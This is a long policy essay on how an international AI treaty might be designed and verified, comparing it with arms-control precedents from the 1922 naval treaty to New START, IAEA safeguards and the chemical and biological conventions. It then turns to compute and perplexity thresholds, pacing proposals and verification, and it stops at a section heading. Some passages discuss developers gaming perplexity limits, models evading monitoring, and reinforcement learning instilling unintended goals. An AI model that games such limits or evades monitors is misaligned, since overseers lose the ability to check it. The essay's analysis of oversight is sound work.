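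Some of Wagman's warning signs are much easier for a rival to see than others. A sudden rise in computing shows up in chip purchases and electricity use, but evidence of how much research AI is doing is in companies' internal records. Anthropic let METR study such records but kept much of the most telling evidence from the public, and it would probably show Chinese inspectors less than it showed METR. A first agreement could use computing growth to trigger a slowdown and leave the other signs to each country's own evaluators, but dangerous progress that needed little extra computing would then not trigger one.

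## What do nuclear and other arms-control regimes teach?

Governments have negotiated limits on weapons, and ways to check them, for more than a century. The oldest agreement with a clear lesson for AI covered battleships, and its limits held for over a decade without inspections.

### Battleships, 1922

In the Washington Naval Treaty, five powers capped the total weight of their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so the American share allowed 15 ships of the largest size. Naval attachés and spies watched the shipyards for violations.

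The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. Navies responded by building cruisers of almost exactly the permitted 10,000 tons, and Japan and Italy secretly built some that were heavier. Japan, which resented its smaller share of battleships, gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended two years later.

A battleship's size was a fair guide to its fighting power, whereas a data centre's size does not show what its chips are doing. If a treaty limits only the largest training runs, developers will have a reason to do as much as they can just below the limit, as navies did with cruisers.

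### The Baruch Plan, 1946

When the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered to hand the technology to an international body. A panel guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or run the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. Inspectors would not have to guess a government's intentions, because any such plant outside the authority's control would break the rules.

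The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch's main change was to add punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and discussing controls afterwards. The United States rejected that order because it wanted working controls before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet Union would not accept controls while the Americans were still armed with them.

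In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped them. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as judging forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up.

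Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They also warn against drawing too much from a single case. Soviet policy did move a little. Stalin agreed in November 1946 to propose special inspection bodies, and in 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a plan that a French adviser at the talks, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), considered very similar to the later Non-Proliferation Treaty.

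The United States and China could reach the same deadlock over AI if each insisted that the other make the first irreversible concession. They would also lack two advantages that negotiators had in 1946. People had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, while the dangers of AI are harder to picture. Governments controlled nuclear research, whereas private companies lead in AI and already earn money from it.

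### Three inspections or seven, 1963

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. States can detect an explosion in the atmosphere from abroad, but an underground test may look like an earthquake on a seismograph. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how experts from both sides agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some events that instruments could not identify.

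The Americans at first asked for 20 visits a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and came back with two or three a year later. By February 1963 Washington had reduced its demand to seven, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had already offered two to four visits. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and no interpreter had been in the room, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

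A government could still have cheated under either number. The original American request implies about 100 unidentified events a year. If five of them were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 14% chance of finding at least one test, seven would have a 31% chance, and twenty a 68% chance. Real inspectors would do better because they would go to the most suspicious sites first. Even so, Daley is right that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should tolerate.

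Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later explained in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His explanation illustrates the transparency-security trade-off. On 15 July 1963 he withdrew even the offer of two or three visits, according to the State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. Three weeks later the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which they could monitor without entering one another's territory. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but underground testing became routine and the arms race continued.

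An AI treaty could make the same compromise by limiting only what satellites can find. Such a treaty would be easier to agree on, but developers would move their work to whatever it didn't cover.

Bad technical evidence also hurt the nuclear test-ban talks. American officials became more demanding after new data suggested that tests were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought, but Burr and Montford note that the data were wrong. Governments would therefore do well to test ways of monitoring AI before they negotiate how many inspections they need.

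### SALT and the view from space

By 1972 satellites could photograph missile silos, and the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) relied on them to check compliance, without requiring either side to admit foreign inspectors. It froze the number of land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, with separate limits for submarines. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other "national technical means" of verification, and not to hide launchers from them.

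However, satellites could not show how many warheads were inside each missile. An American Minuteman III could carry three and a Soviet SS-18 could carry ten, so 100 Soviet silos might hold 1,000 warheads and still count as 100 launchers. Under SALT II, signed in 1979, once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having several. The US Senate never approved the treaty, though both sides mostly kept to its limits for some years. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, credits SALT with preparing the way for later cuts.

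Better algorithms are like extra warheads on a missile, since they let a developer get more capability out of the same data centre. A treaty could copy the SALT II counting rule by assuming that every accelerator at a site runs at full speed on restricted work. This would be simple to check but very unpopular with cloud companies, because most of their chips are used for other work.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

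The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the middle of 1991. Inspectors checked the initial counts, watched the destruction and made visits at short notice.

Each side could also station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. American inspectors could measure and X-ray large containers leaving the factory but had no right to tour it. Monitors at the gate of a chip factory could similarly count the accelerators leaving without learning how the factory makes them.

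A total ban is easier to check than a numerical limit, because finding one forbidden missile is enough to prove a violation. The ban in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had no end date, but the right to inspect ended in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of building a new banned missile, it had no right under the treaty to inspect. The United States withdrew in 2019.

The 1991 START treaty limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, down from more than 10,000. In *New START on the Brink*, Liang and Kimball (2026) credit such agreements with dramatic reductions since the Cold War.

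New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to protect their design. If a country had lied about one missile in ten, checking ten at random would have had a 65% chance of exposing the lie.

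Sampling would also suit data centres, but inspectors would need something to compare with the declaration. Although they can count warheads under a cover, they cannot tell what accelerators are computing by looking at them.

### After New START

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 after trying to use the treaty to discourage American aid to Ukraine, as Drozdenko (2026) writes in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals.

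President Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for another year, but Washington never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump wanted a new treaty instead, and American officials wanted it to deal with Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. In late September, the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

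On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept a cap because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). Trump said China responded to a request to stop building warheads by asking whether the United States would give up 2,000 of its own.

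An AI treaty could begin with two countries, since the United States and China are well ahead of the rest, but it would be vulnerable to disputes over other issues. China dropped nuclear talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023, citing arms sales to Taiwan. In 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane shortly before a summit that might have settled the test ban. AI inspections that depended entirely on visits would probably stop when both sides most needed information.

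### How the IAEA keeps count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most developed system for monitoring a technology with both civilian and military uses. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The agency checks that these countries use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and these checks are called "safeguards".

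The basic method, material accountancy, works much like a bank statement. A plant records everything that enters and leaves, and inspectors compare the records with what they measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg, it should have 450 kg left. If inspectors measure 447 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen them, they may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, enough for several bombs. The agency therefore also uses seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between inspections.

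The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material matters. This is roughly the amount with which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that it is not the minimum needed for a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
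| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | One year |

The right-hand column gives the agency's "timely detection" targets, which reflect how long a country would need to turn the material into part of a weapon. The agency assumes that the country has already built and tested the rest of the weapon, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Separated plutonium would then be ready within weeks. Low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel, would need further enrichment first.

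These definitions affect the IAEA's budget. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same. Member states already underfund the agency, so the number is politically sensitive as well as technical.

Inspectors also have to plan for concealment. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a country takes a significant quantity of material at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes a little at a time. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kg, which a country could accumulate within a year by taking about 700 grams a month. It might also overstate how much material it has discarded as waste, or borrow material from another plant on the day of an inspection. A data centre operator could similarly report working chips as broken or borrow chips to fill empty racks.

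### What Iraq hid next door

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA inspected the facilities it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place in buildings next to ones the agency was inspecting, as Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) recount in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. Before the war, inspectors mostly had access to particular points inside declared facilities and knew little about the rest of the country.

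The agency had been checking whether countries' declarations were correct, but it also needed to check whether they were complete. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which countries report much more about their nuclear industry, including research, manufacturing and exports. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site and investigate questions at other locations. They can also take environmental samples, since tiny traces of uranium or plutonium can reveal undeclared work.

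The protocol was an improvement, but it took six years to negotiate, even though Iraq had just lost a war and could not obstruct the talks. It is also voluntary. By December 2021, 138 countries had brought it into force, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

A bigger problem for anyone who wants an "IAEA for AI" is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that these countries choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection and can withdraw material from safeguards. The IAEA has therefore never had to stop a superpower from building a weapon. An AI treaty between Washington and Beijing would have to restrain the most powerful countries, so INF and New START are better political precedents,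 even though the IAEA has better methods.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Member states declared about 72,000 tonnes of these weapons, and the OPCW confirmed in 2023 that they had destroyed them all. The treaty also sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, with stricter rules for those that have fewer peaceful uses. OPCW inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, where companies are allowed to protect trade secrets. For AI, these visits are the closest precedent for regular international inspections of private industry.

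The Chemical Weapons Convention did not stop every violation. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Governments were also reluctant to use the inspectors' broad powers to look for hidden weapons. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

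The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States objected that they would expose its biodefence work and companies' secrets without reliably catching cheats.

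The objection had some force, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small vial, often with equipment that also makes vaccines, which leaves inspectors little to count. But without inspections, the Soviet Union was able to run an enormous biological weapons programme for almost two decades and face only suspicion.

| Agreement | How states checked it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
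| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Attachés and spies | Battleship limits held until 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | International ownership and inspection | Never adopted |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Monitoring from outside | Testing moved underground |
| SALT I, 1972 | Satellites | Launchers frozen, warheads increased |
| INF, 1987 | Inspectors at bases and factory gates | Missiles destroyed; US left in 2019 |
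| New START, 2010 | Data exchanges and 18 inspections a year | Expired in 2026 without a successor |
| IAEA safeguards | Material accounts, seals, cameras, visits | Missed Iraq's programme, then expanded |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors, including in industry | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria cheated |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Large secret Soviet programme |

### Are chips like plutonium?

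Advanced chips come from even fewer suppliers than controlled nuclear goods, and inspectors can count them by serial number instead of weighing them, as they would powdered nuclear material. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. They think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

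A significant quantity would be harder to define for chips than for plutonium, for which it is eight kilograms, because a few chips running for a long time can do as much computation as many chips running briefly. In 2024, Belfield described 10²⁶ FLOP as an emerging threshold for extra scrutiny of training runs. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s running at 40% of peak speed, could finish a run of that size in about two days. Monthly inspections like the IAEA's would come far too late, so monitoring would have to be continuous.

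If the operator wrote off 1% of the chips as broken and secretly installed them elsewhere, those 14,000 chips would need about 207 days for the same run. An inspection every few months might catch that in time, but algorithms keep improving. If the computation needed halved every year, then three years later the diverted chips could train an equally capable model in 26 days. An AI agency would therefore have to keep revising its quantities, whereas the IAEA has used the same ones for enriched uranium since 1980.

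Civilian and forbidden uses are harder to separate for AI chips than for uranium. A country cannot make a bomb from ordinary reactor fuel without enriching it further, which gives inspectors time to react. But the operator of a large cluster of AI chips can switch it from serving customers to training by changing the software. Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that can run models but not train them, which might become the equivalent of reactor fuel. Until such chips are common, inspectors would have to monitor machines that much of the economy uses.

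Extra capability may also keep its value longer in AI than in nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can retaliate after any attack, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept equal limits. They see no obvious point at which more AI capability would stop being useful. For a similar reason, Daley thinks arms control offers useful methods for AI but not a strategic model.

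Material accounting can detect stolen plutonium because the theft leaves a gap in the accounts. It doesn't work at all for algorithms and weights, because someone can copy them without removing the original. A thief needs accelerators to run a copied model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. In this way, a finished model is more like a vial of bacteria than a stock of plutonium. Counting chips could delay the training of a dangerous model, but it would do much less to control one that already existed.

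## What would an AI treaty limit?

Most proposed AI treaties would apply while developers are still training a model, because a finished one is so hard to control. The mildest would only make states announce their largest training runs in advance, as in the US-China agreement that Daley considers. Belfield proposes an international agency to oversee safety rules, and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that follow them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. IFP would slow only the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research.

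| Design | What it restricts | Who would join | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance declaration | Secret training above a compute threshold | The United States and China | Any run, once declared |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Large runs that fail safety rules; chip sales to countries without such rules | Countries that want advanced chips | Training below the threshold |
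| MIRI's draft | All training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research towards superintelligence | The United States and China, then nearly every country | Existing models, small training runs, specialised AI |
| IFP's pacing | Automated AI research beyond a danger threshold | American companies, and other countries if they agree | Use of existing AI, new applications, safety research |

### Permission to train

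Belfield's plan starts with national law. A company would have to tell its government before starting a large training run. Later it might also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually wait for approval. Nuclear operators already write safety cases, and regulators approve some risky biological experiments and rocket launches in advance. The rule would never affect most AI companies, because only a few can afford such runs. Those few start only one or two a year.

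Declaring training runs to other governments would give a rival time to react, though it would not slow anyone down. If a state had to declare a training run 60 days before it began, and training took 90 days, the rival would have 150 days to ask questions or prepare defences before the model existed.

Belfield's International AI Agency would align these national rules and check that governments enforced them. Like the IAEA, it would promote research and share the benefits of the technology. It would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes and test leading models before it tried to inspect data centres.

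The Secure Chips Agreement is meant to give countries a reason to join by allowing only those that comply with the agency's safeguards to import state-of-the-art chips. Suppliers would first give every chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry, then add random audits, and later build security features into the chips.

This is a strong incentive for a country that has to buy its chips abroad, but a weaker one for China, which makes some of its own. It does nothing to restrain the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise does little to restrain the nuclear powers. Belfield also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, which is too slow if companies automate AI research by 2028.

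### A halt

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs, such as a repeat of GPT-2's, would need neither. GPT-4's training used 20 times the 10²⁴ limit, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would therefore forbid new training on a scale that many companies have already reached, though they could keep using their existing models.

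Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting a threshold too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP but five years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small cluster could therefore evade the permit rule fairly easily, but not the ban. Colossus 2 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in half an hour, so monitors would have to watch the largest sites all the time.

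The draft's limit on research is its most contentious part. States would prohibit work on more capable general-purpose AI, and approved training runs could use only approved methods. Research on specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work.

The United States and China would lead the coalition, but Scher and colleagues doubt that two countries are enough. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries alone would gain perhaps a couple of years. The halt they propose would end only after researchers had solved safety problems reliably for years and governments had strong controls on misuse. They accept that the political will does not exist. *An international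 treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft from 2023, also proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical treaties, but no government has adopted it.

Whether a halt makes sense depends on how likely catastrophe is without one. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and they think companies are not on course to make superintelligence safe in time. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, though most gave a lower figure.

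### Pacing

IFP is less sure of the danger and proposes a narrower limit. Under its version of pacing, the government and companies would first agree on which automated research activities are likely to cause severe harm. A company that crossed the threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences.

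Suppose AI has made a company's research four times as fast, and the company then moves half of its research compute to serving customers. Its AI researchers and their experiments would both run at half the scale, which in Cotra's simple model would halve the speed. Research would still be twice as fast as it was before AI sped it up. IFP likewise says that a paced industry might still improve its models much faster than today's industry does.

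IFP does not yet say where the thresholds should be. It wants CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to draft them with companies and outside experts, along with rules on how much human oversight automated research needs. It doesn't recommend pacing now. If the United States paced its own companies, it could enforce the limits through ordinary legal action, but Chinese companies would gain ground. An international rule would avoid that problem, but compliance would be much harder to verify.

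### Why compute, and how a threshold ages

Belfield acknowledges that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct. But developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it, and by then someone may have stolen it. Developers know how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so a compute threshold can trigger scrutiny in time. It also spares the many developers who never come near it.

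The weakness of a compute limit is that the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Epoch AI makes such estimates by comparing models' capabilities with the compute used to train them, and working out how much of the improvement extra compute can explain. Scher and colleagues assume a slower rate, with efficiency tripling each year. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now.

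| Time from now | Sixfold yearly gain | Threefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Three years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

At the sixfold rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall below the threshold of MIRI's ban in about two years and seven months. At the threefold rate, this would take a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of progress at the threefold rate.

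Regulators have tended to expect thresholds to rise. Belfield wrote that the 10²⁶ threshold was meant to increase over time so that it applied only to the few largest models. That makes sense for monitoring the leading developers, but keeping a particular dangerous capability out of reach requires a threshold that falls by a factor of six each year.

A treaty that required states to declare training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would already miss important models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier.

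*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), written under a pseudonym, treats this as very bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring compute. Someone pointed out in reply that McCandlish's statement covers most Claude models but not all, and that the most capable ones may well have used more compute. Even so, a treaty that covers only a company's largest model gives other states a poor picture of what the company can do.

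Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for American regulation, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because it trains models more efficiently, IT之家 reports. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, this tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress.

A treaty that kept lowering its compute threshold would eventually have to cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think monitoring those would be undesirable even if it were possible, so they propose restricting research to avoid it. Negotiators who reject limits on research have to inspect smaller and smaller clusters or accept that a compute limit only delays advanced AI. A two-year delay could still be very valuable if governments used it to improve security and safety.

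### Limiting capability instead

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits".

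That criticism is fair if each company decides for itself when its safeguards are adequate, but too harsh if someone independent decides. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a way to make the limits measurable. Companies would agree on levels of perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to go beyond them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

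Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model reads "The cat sat on the" and gives the correct next word, "mat", a probability of one in four, its perplexity on that word is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A better model might give "mat" a probability of one in two, for a perplexity of 2. Over a long text, the calculation is:

perplexity = e^loss, where loss is the average of −ln(probability given to each correct word)

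A treaty could limit capability by setting a minimum perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee calls perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute alone because it takes account of better algorithms, which a compute threshold does not.

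OpenAI's figures show how much progress a compute count might miss. The company published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the logarithm fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14% a year.

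Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's figures, but saw three drawbacks. The most important is that perplexity doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

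Kaplan's second worry is that a company could cheat by changing its training so that the perplexity score gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would notice a trick that crude, but might struggle to decide whether a subtler change was cheating or a legitimate new method.

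Limiting only pretraining would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give a model goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A badly designed limit could therefore make models less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also worries companies could spend the delay finding better ways to train.

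Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused improvements an overhang. If a limit lasted two years while algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, a developer could start its next run with methods 36 times as efficient. Capability might jump when the limit ended, and someone could steal the methods before then. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because it would delay dangerous systems and companies could add further limits later.

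Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could stretch a year's progress to at most 23 months. Ivanov is unsure that the result would apply to those companies, since under a limit they would put more effort into everything it didn't cover.

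Kaplan would therefore also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic has set itself a simple limit of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

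These proposals are for companies, but governments could use the same measurements in a treaty. Compute would determine which training runs a state has to declare before they start, and tests of the finished model would determine how its developer may use it. Using both would help because compute is a poor measure of capability, and capability tests come too late to prevent training. The tests would need an independent judge, which Pachocki's proposal does not include.

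### What limits would cost

The strongest objection to any of these limits is that advanced AI could speed up economic growth and find cures for diseases, and people who need those cures cannot wait. IFP replies that pacing would move resources towards using AI more widely. Scher and colleagues would preserve current models and specialised medical tools, but they admit that a halt would give up other benefits. Because clinical trials are slow, the loss would be smaller for a while.

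The length of delay worth accepting depends heavily on how much it reduces the danger. Suppose a one-year delay lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives on average, more than the roughly 60 million people who die each year from all causes. The delay would be worthwhile even if AI could have prevented all those deaths. If it lowered the chance by only 0.05 points, it would save 4 million lives on average, and a year of faster medical progress might save more.

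Limits could also preserve the advantage of whoever leads when the limits take effect. This is a fair criticism of the Secure Chips Agreement, which would leave supplier countries to decide who gets the best hardware. Belfield replies that the agency would share the benefits of AI with members, but a country might reasonably prefer having its own chips to sharing the benefits of someone else's.

Other treaty designs would let rivals catch up. If every developer had to stop at the same perplexity, a leader six months ahead would stop first and lose its pretraining lead six months later. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft would give up the American lead. IFP wants to avoid penalising cautious countries, but it also recommends tighter controls on chip exports to extend the American lead. Chinese officials might then suspect that pacing was a way to keep them behind, and Washington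 would probably have to offer them something in return.

The remaining worry is that an agency set up to watch a few companies would keep gaining power. A compute threshold makes this more likely as it ages, because inspectors would need access to smaller computers each year. Restricting research avoids some of that growth but requires governments to keep track of researchers, including by interviewing them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, but they argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more.

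That reply will persuade only those who think superintelligence is close. Anyone who doubts it would see a definite loss of freedom for protection against an unlikely danger. IFP's approach is easier for doubters to accept because it relies on an existing body, CAISI. IFP wants CAISI to have 184 staff and a budget of at least $84 million a year. Governments could also give the most intrusive powers an expiry date, but if they failed to agree on a renewal, the limits could lapse, as New START's did.

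## How could inspectors check a declared data centre without learning its secrets?

None of these limits would last long if states could not check compliance. Few governments would let a rival check a data centre by examining its code, data and weights. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to confirm that an operator's account of its work is true while revealing almost nothing else.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the operator did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that the site did no other large job, and that the country has no hidden sites. A careful cheat will choose the kind of violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If they would catch 95% of violations in three of the tasks but only 20% in the other, that cheat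 faces a 20% risk of being caught. The paper covers only work that keeps thousands of advanced chips busy for months, so smaller jobs could go undetected.

### One inspection from start to finish

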